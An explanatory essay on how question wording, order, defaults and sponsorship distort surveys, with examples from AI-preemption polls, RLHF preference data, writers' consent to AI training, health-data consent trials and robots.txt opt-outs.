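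The TechNet poll instead omitted the loss. A voter could pick a national policy without learning that it might cancel a law her own state had passed. The alternative was the most chaotic version of state regulation, with all fifty states issuing mandates. The poll didn't include the arrangement Americans know from the minimum wage, where federal law sets a floor and states may go higher. Somebody who wanted that for AI would reasonably choose the national policy in the TechNet poll and oppose blocking the states in the other.

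A good many voters must be in this position. If both polls describe the same electorate, the smallest possible share of voters who would give both answers is

$$57\%+71\%-100\%=28\%$$

and the true overlap could be as high as 57%. Further down the TechNet questionnaire, 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". So even the trade group's own respondents mostly accepted a role for the states.

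Neither sponsor asked whether a national law should override stronger state protections, or whether voters would still want a single policy if it were weak. Those were the points in dispute in Congress, and the two polls together do not settle them.

Polls by organisations without a side in the dispute show how much results depend on the answers offered. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,330 adults whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. Of these, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. Among those who chose one or the other, 78% chose the federal government, which supports the trade group's claim that people lean towards national rules. But the federal government could take the lead while states still made rules of their own.

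*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that gave 1,001 registered voters a longer list of answers. In that poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. No option came near a majority, and the states were slightly ahead of Congress, perhaps simply because "Congress" appeals to fewer people than "the federal government".

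The missing "not sure" option affects the size of a majority more than its direction here. If a quarter of the TechNet respondents had no opinion, about the share in the other poll, and all of them chose the national policy, removing them would leave 46% for it and 29% for the states. In the first poll, support for the provision would rise only to 43% even if every unsure voter backed it. Explaining the opposite majorities requires looking at what the questions described and what respondents had read beforehand.

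### Questions before the question

TechNet published its full questionnaire, which shows the order of the questions. Before making their first choice, respondents answered three questions about whether adversaries such as China could be winning the AI race, whether a national standard would keep the United States competitive, and whether other countries were moving faster. Even the 71% therefore came from people who had just considered these issues.

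Before the second choice, respondents learned that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year and rated how worried they were that this "fragmented system" would help China. They also judged a series of statements about small companies, national security and American leadership. The only argument for state regulation in this sequence came in a later question, which noted that some people find federal regulation too slow and want states to lead, but only after two sentences about the costs of conflicting laws for startups. The second choice opened with a note that people sometimes change their minds during a survey, then asked what respondents preferred "after learning more".

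All this raised support for a national policy by only four points. Perhaps the respondents' views were fairly firm, or the first three questions had already produced most of the effect. Giving a random half of the sample the choice at the very start, then comparing the two halves, would have shown which explanation was right. Without that comparison, neither figure shows what voters thought before the questionnaire began.

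The press release, TechNet's *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025), leads with the 75%. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025) reports a similar result from the group's June poll of 2,065 voters, with 76% in support "after learning about AI development laws".

The release also changes the meaning of another result. In the survey, 68% of respondents agreed with a statement that state and local authorities may be unable to spot security weaknesses and "should not set national security standards" for AI. The statement makes two claims, so someone who accepted only one of them could not answer accurately. It is also easy to accept, since few people expect a state or a town council to set national security standards. The release omits the word "national" and reports that the 68% agree these authorities "should not set security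 standards". The finding then appears to cover a state law requiring AI companies to test their products for security flaws, which respondents were never asked about.

The Tech Oversight Project primed its respondents in the other direction. Before asking about state laws, it asked for their opinions of Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, and a White House dinner for technology leaders. The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025) goes further. One question first tells respondents that data centres raise energy bills, pollute, and use billions in public money without creating many jobs. It then asks about a law that "forces Big Tech, not taxpayers, to pay for the true cost", wording that makes it hard to say no. Respondents had no "not sure" option, and 85% were in favour.

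Survey questions outside politics also often combine several things. The Authors Guild found that 96% of writers wanted consent and payment, but because this result joins two demands, it doesn't show how many would give up the right to refuse if the payment were good. Defaults in consent questions can also change answers by making one choice easier than the other.

### The tendency to agree

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, perhaps out of politeness or to finish sooner. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, or agreement bias. Each respondent in the TechNet poll judged ten agree-or-disagree statements, and agreeing always suited the sponsor. Between 60% and 72% agreed with each statement.

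A pollster can detect the bias by showing one half of the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose that a share *a* of people agree with anything and that, among the rest, a share *p* sincerely support the statement. Then

$$\text{agree with statement}=a+(1-a)p$$

$$\text{agree with opposite}=a+(1-a)(1-p)$$

and the two add up to 1 + *a*. If 69% agreed with a statement and 46% agreed with its opposite, the total would be 115%, so *a* would be 15% and sincere support would be about 64%. These figures are invented, because TechNet included no reversed statements.

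Its questionnaire does contain a partial check. When asked about the statement that a single national standard was important, 69% of respondents agreed, 12% disagreed and 19% did not know. Two questions later, they made their first choice between national and state policies, with no option to be unsure. Support for the national side hardly changed, at 71%, but support for the other side rose from 12% to 29%. Asking people to agree or disagree with a statement made opposition look much smaller than it was when they had a concrete alternative.

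Habitual agreement probably explains only part of the high figures. In the Tech Oversight Project poll, which used respondents from the same firm, 69% agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce jobs, but only 39% agreed that it would improve the economy and 45% disagreed, so many respondents were willing to reject a statement. Habitual agreement also can't explain why the two November questions produced opposite majorities. One question offered a choice between two policies, which gave people no statement to agree with. The other asked whether voters supported or opposed a provision, and habitual agreement would have increased support for it, yet most voters opposed it.

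The same bias could affect public input that goes directly into a model. In Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution, participants agreed or disagreed with short statements, and a statement needed about 85% agreement in both opinion groups to pass the cut-off. If 15% of people agreed with anything, a statement could have passed with sincere support from 82% of the others. The error is small because few people oppose a nearly unanimous statement, so few can be miscounted as supporters. It would matter more under a rule that adopted any statement with a bare majority.

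### An experiment on assisted dying

Comparing polls by different sponsors leaves some doubt about which difference between the polls affected the results. An experiment removes that doubt by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a questionnaire. TechNet seems to have done this once. About half of its sample responded to the statement that "individual states" should not control AI development for the whole country, and 17% of them disagreed. The other half read "large states like California or Texas" instead, and 23% of them disagreed.

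Magelssen, Supphellen and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger test in Norway, reported in *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*. They chose assisted dying because surveys often feature in the public debate about it and each side has its preferred terms. Of 22,660 people invited from a web panel, 3,050 completed one of four randomly assigned versions of the questionnaire.

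Half of the participants read an introduction that defined euthanasia as intentional killing at a person's request, then answered abstract questions about whether assisted suicide or euthanasia should be allowed for certain groups. The others read about a particular patient in great pain and a doctor who acts "after careful consideration". Their introduction described assisted dying as "self-determined ending of life", a phrase a Norwegian campaign group often uses.

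Magelssen and colleagues also varied the order of the cases. Half of each group began with terminal and chronic illness, and half began with the more controversial cases of people with a mental illness and people who were simply tired of life. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree with allowing it) to 5 (strongly agree), so 3 is neutral.

| Case | Abstract wording | Patient's story | Illness questions first | Controversial questions first |
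|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted suicide, terminal illness | 3.78 | 4.11 | 3.85 | 4.03 |
| Euthanasia, terminal illness | 3.63 | 3.77 | 3.65 | 3.75 |
| Assisted dying, chronic illness | 2.84 | 3.67 | 3.03 | 3.47 |
| Assisted dying, mental illness | 2.02 | 2.27 | 2.03 | 2.26 |
| Assisted dying, tired of life | 1.88 | 2.16 | 1.82 | 2.21 |

The average for chronic illness moved by 0.83, from the opposing side of the scale to the supporting side. That is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for a change in presentation. Changing the order of the questions moved the same average by 0.44. Magelssen and colleagues suggest that rejecting the controversial cases first let people accept the chronic case and still feel moderate.

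The last two rows of the table are also relevant to the AI polls. The questions about mental illness and being tired of life were identical in both versions, yet people who had read the patient's story answered them more favourably, because the effect of the earlier material had carried over. The same could happen in any questionnaire that takes people through one side's concerns for several minutes before asking for their opinion.

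The largest result, 0.83, may partly be a response to a different policy. The abstract question covers everyone with an incurable chronic disease, while the story describes great suffering that treatment cannot sufficiently relieve. Most people with a chronic disease are not in that condition, so someone could sincerely reject the policy in the abstract question and approve of the one in the story. Magelssen and colleagues reply that people typically have a patient in great pain in mind anyway, but they make this argument about dying patients, for whom it is more convincing. The order effect doesn't have this problem, since each order was used equally with both wordings.

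The same objection applies to the November polls, where the policies differed in substance as well as presentation. Strictly speaking, a framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording, order or presentation alone. By that definition, some of the gap between the 57% and the 71% is a framing effect, and some comes from voters reasonably giving different answers to different questions.

Magelssen and colleagues also cite an Australian study that asked the same patients several versions of a question. Of these patients, 79% supported "the idea of euthanasia", but only 34% believed that a doctor should be able to "deliberately bring about a patient's death". Advocates on either side could have cited a majority from this study.

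In the Norwegian results, a majority supported assisted dying for terminal illness in every version of the question, and no version produced a majority for people tired of life. The majority changed sides only for chronic illness. Wording, like selection bias, is therefore most likely to reverse a majority when opinion is close to evenly divided. A fairly ordinary question can turn 55% support into a minority, but it would take an extraordinary one to do the same to 90%.

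### People without a settled view

Wording can have such large effects partly because many people have not made up their minds before the interview. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that when the same people answered the same policy questions months apart, the correlation between their answers was often close to zero. He called such answers non-attitudes. The person has no opinion but answers anyway, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

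John Zaller offered a different explanation in 1992. People hold many partial and conflicting thoughts about an issue, which he called considerations, and they answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose a voter has five thoughts about AI laws. Three favour the states, such as a wish to protect local children, and two favour national rules, such as a fear of falling behind China. If each is equally likely to come to mind, she will choose national rules 40% of the time. If earlier questions about China make each national thought twice as likely to come to mind as each state one, the chance rises to 4/7, or 57%. An electorate of voters like her would produce opposite majorities in polls with and without the China questions, even if nobody's beliefs changed.

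Opinions about AI seem to be more stable than Converse's extreme cases. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for new data centres near their homes. For comparison, it was 0.66 for how often they used AI, a matter of fact that also changes over time. These correlations suggest that people weren't answering at random, though many may still have changed their answers.

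The choice between federal and state regulation is probably less settled. A third of the Annenberg respondents were not sure who should take the lead, including 42% of those who had not used AI in the past month and 28% of heavy users. The researchers asked this question only once, so it is unclear how stable the answers are. A "not sure" option filters out some people who have no real opinion, but not those who choose a side on a whim.

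### The same problem in training data

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat every rating of a chatbot's answer as a preference. They examined two public datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100.

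One PRISM participant saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues class this as a non-attitude, since it is hard to imagine what view about a greeting would lead to those scores. They attribute other cases to constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

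In PluriHarms, a substantial minority of ratings depended heavily on wording. One person scored two requests for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0 when the requests used different technical terms. Across three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 71% of people's paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only three pairs and one researcher decided what counted as equivalent.

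To see whether this could change what a model learns, Ghafouri and colleagues measured each rater's inconsistency. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

They then simulated panels of five raters in which the majority decided whether each request was harmful. Removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so the errors did not cancel out. A developer who filtered raters this way would probably get a stricter model.

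It is less clear that the result would be better. The formula compares scores for different requests on the same theme, and a careful rater may have good reason to score a mild privacy question far below a serious one, so filtering could remove careful raters along with careless ones. Some labels would also flip by chance in panels of five. In a separate count, 17 prompts flipped when panels were limited to the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 flipped when they were limited to the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a model's training. The 18.6% does show that choosing whose ratings to trust can decide many individual labels.

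Raters are also limited by the answers they are shown, much as voters were by the choice between one national policy and fifty state ones. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. In one example, a user is grieving a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but ratings cannot reveal this if every candidate reply is secular. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled from a model contained any that reflected traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model for four answers representing diverse values. OpenAI's participants in 2025 also ranked four answers per prompt, so their rankings could only express preferences that those answers covered.

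Ghafouri and colleagues write that in many areas the preference does not exist before the question. In those areas, there is no purer opinion for a better question to uncover. They don't conclude that answers are meaningless, because some are far more reliable than others. They count a preference as genuine if it stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, fits the person's related views, and predicts what the person does. A constructed preference still carries some information, as long as the analyst remembers which wording produced it. They would exclude non-attitudes, which carry no information, or give them less weight.

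That test applies loosely to the polls on state AI laws. Between 55% and 57% of respondents opposed blocking the states in three polls, which used different wordings and came from two sponsors and two polling firms. The preference for national leadership appeared in both the trade group's poll and the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, but disappeared when Fox News offered more options. Many voters probably hold both views, though opposition to blocking the states was more consistent across polls. A developer who had seen only one of the November polls would have missed about half of what those voters wanted.

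## What people say about consent, and how defaults and terms change it

The voters in those polls could sincerely give opposite answers because the questions described different policies. Questions about consent cause similar confusion. A novelist may want a law requiring AI companies to ask before training on her books, be willing to agree for a decent fee, and still never answer an email offering her that fee.

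A consent preference is what a person says about whether, how and on what terms others should ask before using her work or data. Surveys often fail to distinguish the rule she wants for everyone from the terms she would accept for herself. Both can differ from how she responds to a real request. The usual rules are opt-in, which requires permission before use, and opt-out, which allows use unless the person objects.

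### One survey, several headlines

Britain's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) collects money for writers from uses of their work where individual deals are not practical. In the summer of 2024 it emailed its members a questionnaire about AI, promoted it on social media, and received 13,574 replies. ALCS's *A Brave New World?* gives the results, including these five:

| What ALCS asked | Yes | No | Unsure or "it depends" |
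|---|---|---|---|
| Should you be asked for permission if AI models train on your work? | 91% | 3% | 7% |
| Would you want payment even without credit? | 96% | 4% | Not offered |
| If ALCS could secure compensation for future training, where individual deals are not viable, would you want to be part of this? | 81% | 5% | 14% |
| Would you be happy to support a licence for AI training on works? | 48% | 17% | 35% |
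| Would you expect to be able to opt out of any licensing scheme? | 72% | 5% | 23% |

Only the question about permission concerns the general rule. The others concern terms, and none records what writers did when offered a licence.

Readers might think British writers oppose AI training if shown only the 91%, or are keen on it if shown only the 81%. The question behind the 81% promises compensation and rules out individual deals, so the obvious alternative is to get nothing, and a writer who would rather nobody trained on her books could still say yes. When ALCS asked about a licence to train AI without mentioning money, support fell to 48% and opposition more than tripled. ALCS reported the 81% in its summary but the 48% only in the tables at the back.

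The compensation question received 11,008 yes answers, and the plainer one received 6,497. So at least 4,511 of the people who wanted to be part of a compensation scheme, or 41%, did not say they would be happy to support a training licence. They were not necessarily being inconsistent, because the plainer question referred to a web page describing the licence, and some respondents may have disliked the details or never opened the page. Even on that question, nearly three times as many people supported the licence as opposed it.

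The press drew very different headlines from the same data. Holloway's *Report Finds Half of Writers Support AI Licensing Deals* used the lower level of support. The Express Tribune's *With a collective licence, UK authors get a slice* reported that 81% supported a collective licence if it ensured compensation and transparency, although the question did not mention transparency. Publishers Weekly opened with the finding that only 7% of authors who knew AI had been trained on their work had given permission.

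That 7% is 73 of the 1,046 respondents who thought a model had trained on their work, and 46 of the 73 were academics. It describes what AI companies and publishers had done, as far as writers knew, and cannot show how many writers would agree if asked. Another 180 of the 1,046 did not know whether they or their publisher had given permission. Of all respondents, 77% did not know whether a model had trained on their work.

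The 72% is the easiest figure to misuse. Someone in favour of letting AI companies train on everything until a writer objects could say that most writers want an opt-out. But ALCS had asked about leaving a licensing scheme, and most of the same people wanted developers to ask first. At least

$$91\%+72\%-100\%=63\%$$

of respondents must have given both answers. ALCS did not ask whether it should need a writer's prior yes before including her work in the scheme.

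The 96% figure has a different weakness, which is that people can want payment for a use and still want to prevent it. Some respondents worried that accepting money would look like approval. One wrote that payment could only be compensation for theft, not a licence granted after the fact.

ALCS had a clear interest in the answers, because the survey was partly meant to find out what members thought of two licences it might offer. According to The Bookseller's *ALCS launches AI report in parliament of 13500 authors showing major concerns*, ALCS presented the findings to an audience at the House of Commons in December 2024. The following April, according to ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025), ALCS agreed to the development of a collective AI licence, and its chief executive cited the survey in support. The survey also asked who should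 manage AI licensing for the writer. The options were ALCS (chosen by 81%), the writer's publisher (4%) and "not sure". There was no option for writers who wanted to negotiate for themselves or who wanted no licensing at all.

A collecting society benefits if writers insist on being asked and paid and are willing to grant a licence, but it does badly if they refuse outright. The 81% therefore calls for the most caution, while the 48% deserves some extra credence because it was less convenient for ALCS. Evidence of the demand for permission and payment also comes from outside ALCS. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that fiction writers called for informed consent and fair payment in an academic survey, even though a third of the novelists used AI themselves.

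There is little evidence yet on how writers respond to a real licence. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* cites a 2025 finding that such licensing through collecting societies "remains rare in the EU". Australia's Copyright Agency (2026) reports that the first stage of the British scheme opened in March 2026 by inviting publishers to opt in. The law firm Wiggin describes it as wholly voluntary for publishers. Uptake will show how many publishers find the terms acceptable, but a publisher's decision to opt in is only indirect evidence of what its authors want.

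### The terms behind a yes

Two interview studies help explain why so many writers answered "not sure". In the larger one, *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 North American writers, including novelists, poets and fan fiction authors, for about an hour each. The researchers took their initial questions from the news, lawsuits, and organisations such as the Authors Guild, then revised them five times as the writers raised other concerns. They found that the writers' reasoning did not always match how those sources represented it.

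For example, the original questions did not cover what sort of institution was collecting the writing. Early interviews showed that some writers cared a great deal whether it was a company, a non-profit or a research group, so the researchers began asking everyone. A fixed questionnaire contains only the conditions its sponsor thought of beforehand, and a union or collecting society will naturally think first of the ones it negotiates over.

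The conditions in the interviews varied widely:

- **Purpose.** Several writers would gladly contribute to a model that supported literacy or helped people without access to education. A poet said he would be more interested in opting in if he knew what the result would be.
- **Competition.** A fantasy novelist would consider consenting if nobody could use the model to compete with her, but thought this impossible to enforce.
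- **Payment.** Writers who lived off their books were the most likely to insist on it. Others doubted that one book among millions could earn much, and one did not want "a check for 23 cents".
- **The particular work.** Some would release older writing from which they had already had the benefit. One novelist did not want a model to train on past books, for fear of being stuck with an old voice while trying to become a better writer.

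So the same writer could agree to let a university train on her early stories but refuse to let a technology company train on her latest novel. If a survey question is about "your work" and "AI", she has to average over these cases or answer about whichever comes to mind. Writers from similar backgrounds also disagreed. Some from under-represented racial groups wanted their writing in the training data to make models more diverse, while one Black writer feared that a model would blend such work into a supposedly universal art that served white people.

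Trust affected the answers too. Several writers would have agreed to limited uses but did not believe that a company would keep to the limits. Their refusal may reflect that distrust rather than an objection to the uses themselves, and stronger enforcement might change it. When Gero and colleagues asked writers who would best represent their interests, they did not choose governments, publishers, universities or technology companies. Some relied on their agents, but most would trust only other writers. This supports listening to writers' organisations, though not necessarily accepting their questionnaires.

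For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people who earned money from visual art and design, writing or programming. They examined the "3 Cs" of consent, credit and compensation. The slogan dates from a 2017 effort to protect Indigenous cultural property, and creative workers have since used it against AI companies. The researchers concluded that the role of these three demands in protecting workers "is not as straightforward as the current discourse may suggest". They also cited research in which creative workers gave up payment in return for credit. ALCS asked whether writers would want payment without credit, but not which they would choose if they could have only one, though one respondent volunteered that he would prefer the acknowledgement.

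We can't tell from these studies how common any of these views is. Gero and colleagues deliberately looked for variety, partly among people they knew, and 33 or 20 interviews would be too few to estimate a percentage anyway. The interviews are much more useful for showing the different views that a single survey percentage may combine.

The MIT Press survey of academic authors is somewhere between an interview study and a poll, because the authors answered in their own words and the researchers sorted the replies into categories. Gero also worked on this survey, so it is not fully independent of Gero's other study. MIT Press ran it to guide its own licensing of books to AI companies. Brand and colleagues count half of the authors as open to licensing, but that half holds very different views. It includes an author who hoped his work would join "a universal knowledge bank" and one who did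 not agree with the practice but believed it was inevitable and wanted payment.

The price could also turn many of these conditional answers into refusals. Some authors expected pennies, while others wanted about as much as they had earned from sales of the book, or even hundreds of thousands of dollars per book. If a developer could pay $500 a book, far fewer than half of authors would agree, though the published results do not show how many. Many authors also wanted any system that drew on their work to credit it reliably. Some respondents doubted that this was technically possible, because each book's influence is spread across the whole model. If they are right, authors who made credit a condition would in effect be refusing.

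### Health records and the people who never reply

Gero and colleagues knew of no language model trained on creative writing contributed with the writers' consent, so creators have had few chances to act on their stated preferences. Medical researchers have asked people for their data many times, and their records show how people's choices on consent forms compare with the preferences they state.

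Even the consent rule people say they want depends on who would receive the data. Braunack-Mayer, Fabrianesi and colleagues (2021), in *Sharing Government Health Data With the Private Sector*, asked 2,537 Australians about sharing health records, without names or addresses, with companies that make drugs and medical devices. About 55% preferred opt-in (53% in the paper's abstract). Opt-out, refusing to share at all, and not needing to know each got about 13%. Yet between 52% and 58% were willing to share their data, depending on the purpose. Many people evidently wanted the company to ask and expected to say yes.

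Of those who chose opt-in, 63% wanted to be asked every time, 24% wanted to give general consent with an occasional reminder, and the rest wanted to consent once. Around a third of the whole sample therefore wanted a separate request for each use, which would be very hard to arrange for a dataset containing millions of people's records or books.

Another Australian survey got almost the reverse result. *A systematic literature review of attitudes towards secondary use and sharing* (2021), by Hutchings, Loomes and colleagues, describes a 2016 survey of 919 hospital patients about the use of their medical data for research. Of these patients, 54% preferred opt-out, 28% preferred opt-in and 19% had no preference. The people and the questions differed, so the recipient may not explain the whole gap, but whether data goes to medical researchers or to a drug company very likely makes some difference.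 When surveys about AI training do not name the developer or the purpose, respondents have to imagine them.

The Australian government launched My Health Record, an online summary of a person's health, as an opt-in system in 2012 and switched it to opt-out in 2018. About one in ten Australians opted out. When Braunack-Mayer and colleagues asked their respondents the following year, 41% said they had a record, 36% said they did not, and 23% were unsure. If the sample resembled the country, around half of the respondents had a record without knowing it, so the 90% who stayed in the system did not all decide to.

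A randomised trial shows how much a default alone can matter. In 2009, researchers wrote to the families of 1,129 babies born at a South Australian hospital, asking to link the babies' vaccination and hospital records to check vaccine safety. As *Parent perspectives on consent for the linkage of data* explains, the letter arrived six weeks after the birth, and parents had four weeks to reply by form, telephone or email. Half the letters asked parents to opt in, and half said the researchers would use the records unless parents opted out.

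de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health*, report the result. Under opt-in, 120 of 564 families agreed, or 21.3%. Under opt-out, 25 of 565 objected, or 4.4%, so the consent rate was 95.6%. Because chance decided which letter each family got, the two groups should have held much the same views. If the letters themselves did not change anyone's mind, the share of families who would have stayed silent under either rule is about

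$$100\%-21.3\%-4.4\%=74.3\%$$

The researchers' choice of default decided whether these families took part. The true share of families willing to take part could be anywhere from 21%, if all the silent families were unwilling, to 96%, if they were all willing. Neither consent rate narrows that range. Some silent parents may have had firm views, but parents with a six-week-old baby have many other reasons not to return a form.

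The trial is one of 15 studies in the review by de Man and colleagues. In the 13 that used only opt-in, an average of 84% of people agreed, weighted by study size. In the only study that used just opt-out, 96.8% agreed. This gap is much smaller than the one in the trial, but it is misleading because people were asked in different ways. About two thirds of the people in the opt-in studies were asked at the end of a telephone interview or while registering at a hospital, when ignoring a request takes more effort than answering it. Both opt-out groups were asked by post, and when opt-in requests were also made by post, the average was 56.5%.

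Consent rates in the opt-in studies ranged from 18.6% to 99%. Reminders increased consent, and people agreed more often to research in general (90%) than to one particular study (79%). Most of these differences come from comparing separate studies with different patients, so they are only suggestive. Still, readers can learn very little from a consent rate without knowing how people were asked.

Opt-in also changed who took part. In the vaccine trial, mothers with a university education were more than three times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by about 16, and the highest earners were twice as likely as the lowest. Among families who received the opt-out letter, consent did not vary significantly with education or income. So people who actively agree can be as unrepresentative as people who answer a survey, and for similar reasons.

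It is unclear how far this applies to AI training. Professional writers have money and reputation at stake, so they would probably reply more often than new parents did. None of the studies of creators described above randomly assigned people to different wordings or defaults for consent to AI training, so they can't show how large the effect is. ALCS could have measured the effect of wording by putting the compensation question to a random half of its 13,574 respondents and the plainer licence question to the other half. With that many respondents, a difference of as little as two percentage points would have stood out from chance.

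### Opt-outs on the web

Website owners, unlike novelists, already have a way to refuse. Many sites have a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of the site that each crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) may visit. Owners can use it to block AI companies' crawlers. This refusal has legal significance in the European Union, where the law lets people mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has reserved that use.

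In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked who had written the robots.txt files that a company could easily treat as a giant survey of consent. In October 2026 he visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl, an archive that is the main source of web data for AI training, and found 3,445,751 working sites. He collected their robots.txt files and other machine-readable signals, then compared them with each other and with the standard files of website platforms and hosting companies.

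Only 1.3% of sites (45,837) opted out of AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Defaults set by platforms or hosting companies produced 78% of opt-outs in the Czech Republic, 71% in Slovakia, and between 15% and 20% in the other three countries. Lawenda calls this delegated consent, a signal that an intermediary sets on behalf of its users.

The table compares services that opt sites out by default with services whose customers have to turn the setting on.

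| Service | Starting position | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, online shops in Poland | Opted out | 95% |
| Shoptet, online shops in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary | Opted out | 60% to 67% |
| Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt file | Not opted out | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Not opted out | 0.2% |

It is hard to think of a difference in opinion that would produce gaps this large, although these owners were not assigned to services at random and Polish shopkeepers may differ from Squarespace users. Shoptet's history also suggests that defaults explain the gaps better than opinion does. In archived copies of 25 of its shops, the opt-out line appeared on 23 between August and September 2026, which suggests that the company added it to thousands of sites in one release. A trial shop opened in November had the opt-out already selected.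 Only about 1% of Shoptet shops carried a line permitting every use.

Without that template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, assuming the shops would not have opted out some other way. Someone tracking the rate through the late summer could have reported that Czech opinion had hardened dramatically, when in fact one company had changed a setting. In Lawenda's statistical model, the platforms account for about 90% of the difference between the Czech and German rates. This does not prove that the platforms caused the difference, because he identified them from the same files that contain the opt-outs.

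Not every file that appears on only one site and matches no known template reflects a personal decision. Such files made up 42% to 58% of opt-outs in Poland, Hungary and Germany, but 43% of those checked looked software-generated. After Lawenda removed trivial differences such as the site's own name, only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites had a unique file.

Reading the other 98.7% as agreement would be just as wrong. An owner may never have heard of robots.txt, may not know that her platform has a setting, or may want AI assistants to find her shop. She may also not own the rights to what is on the site. For example, a poet whose work appears in an online magazine doesn't control the magazine's robots.txt. Some refusals don't appear in the data, because Cloudflare can block AI crawlers within its own network without changing any file on the site.

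Popular sites were far more likely to opt out. In each country, sites on a list of the most popular were between 3.6 and 13 times as likely to opt out as the rest, and 31% of the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000 did so. Their owners may have lawyers and technical staff, or their content may be worth more to AI companies. Lawenda had no data on owners' resources or wishes and could not tell which. If small sites opt out less mainly because they lack staff, many of their owners would also refuse were it easier to do so.

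The lists had a selection bias because they were made from Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler rarely get into the archive, and the lists leave out some of the sites that opted out. Slovakia publishes all its registered domains, which allowed Lawenda to draw 10,000 at random. In this sample, 4.3% of working sites opted out, compared with 2.9% on the Common Crawl list, so the list had missed about a third of the country's opt-outs. Defaults produced 30% of opt-outs in the random sample, compared with 71% on the list. The high Czech and Slovak shares of opt-outs produced by defaults are therefore probably too high for the countries' webs as a whole, though 30% is still a lot of opt-outs that site owners may not know about.

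Lawenda points to a design that would produce better evidence. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers. Asking at sign-up gets an explicit answer from people who would never look for a setting, which means far fewer recorded decisions are really just silence. This works less well if one answer is already ticked.

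## What sponsors publish, and how far their results lean

ALCS at least published its less convenient figure, the 48% who supported a training licence. Outsiders can't look up a survey that an organisation paid for but never released, so the published surveys on a subject may be the ones with results more favourable to their sponsors.

Sponsor lean is how far, on average, a sponsored survey's result differs from the true figure in the sponsor's favour. Measuring it requires a true figure, which rarely exists for opinions about AI. One does exist for elections, where candidates and their allies commission polls and publish some of them, and the published results can later be compared with the vote count.

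### How far campaign polls lean

The political scientist Charles Franklin studied published polls on the American elections of 2000 and 2002, using The Hotline, a political news service, to identify the partisan ones. According to National Journal's *What Makes A Poll Partisan?*, the partisan polls overstated support for their own candidate by about 2.9 percentage points and understated support for the opponent by roughly as much. Together, these errors would make a tied candidate appear to lead by nearly 6 points.

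HuffPost's *Dueling Partisan Polls Confirm A Toss-Up In Illinois Senate Race* describes a typical case from 2010. A poll for the Republican, Mark Kirk, had him ahead by 42% to 33%. A poll taken on almost the same days and distributed by a Democratic organisation had his opponent, Alexi Giannoulias, ahead by 40% to 37%. The two margins differ by 12 points, so if the sponsors leaned equally, each overstated its candidate's margin by 6 points, in line with Franklin's average, and Kirk was really ahead by 3. A 3-point lead is plausible, because seventeen public polls since June had ranged from a 4-point lead for Kirk to a 2-point lead for Giannoulias.

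The more recent *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"*, from the election newsletter Silver Bulletin, puts the average lean of published presidential campaign polls at about 3 points, and slightly higher for Congress and lesser offices. This seems to refer to the lead, which would make it about half of Franklin's estimate. Individual polls can be much further off. In 2014 the House majority leader, Eric Cantor, lost a primary by 11 points after his campaign published a poll with him 34 points ahead. Washington Monthly (2026) reports a similar miss in Hawaii, where a leaked campaign poll gave a challenger a 7-point lead about a week before he lost by 21.

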